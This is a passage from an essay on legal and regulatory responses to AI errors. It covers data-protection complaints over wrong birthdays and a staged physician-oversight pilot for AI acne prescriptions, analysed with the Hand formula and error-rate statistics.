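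No decision on either complaint seems to have been published, so it's unknown whether the "everyone knows" argument works in data protection law. "Every reasonable step" gives OpenAI some leeway, since retraining a large model to change one date would be very expensive. Teaching a model to decline to give birthdays it doesn't know is much more practical and would prevent the problem for many people at once. An authority could sensibly require that without demanding a model that is never wrong.

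### A rule that expects error

Courts mostly deal with errors after they have done harm, but a regulator can plan for them. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, by Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), describes how it works. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Oversight by physicians then loosens in stages:

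- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The short list keeps L, the size of the potential loss in the Hand formula, small because a badly chosen acne cream will usually do less harm than a badly chosen heart drug. The early reviews lower P, the probability of harm, and reveal the system's error rate before physicians stop checking every case.

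They can't show this precisely. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%, since a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without an error about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). A clean record over 500 patients would lower that figure to about 0.6%. This may be good enough for acne creams. For a drug that could kill one in a hundred patients who received it wrongly, a regulator would want many more reviewed cases before relaxing the checks.

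A record of past decisions is also evidence only about the system that made them. If the company replaces its model after the 500th patient, the new one could make different mistakes, and a weekly sample might take a while to reveal them. Restarting the count after every major change to the model would be safer.
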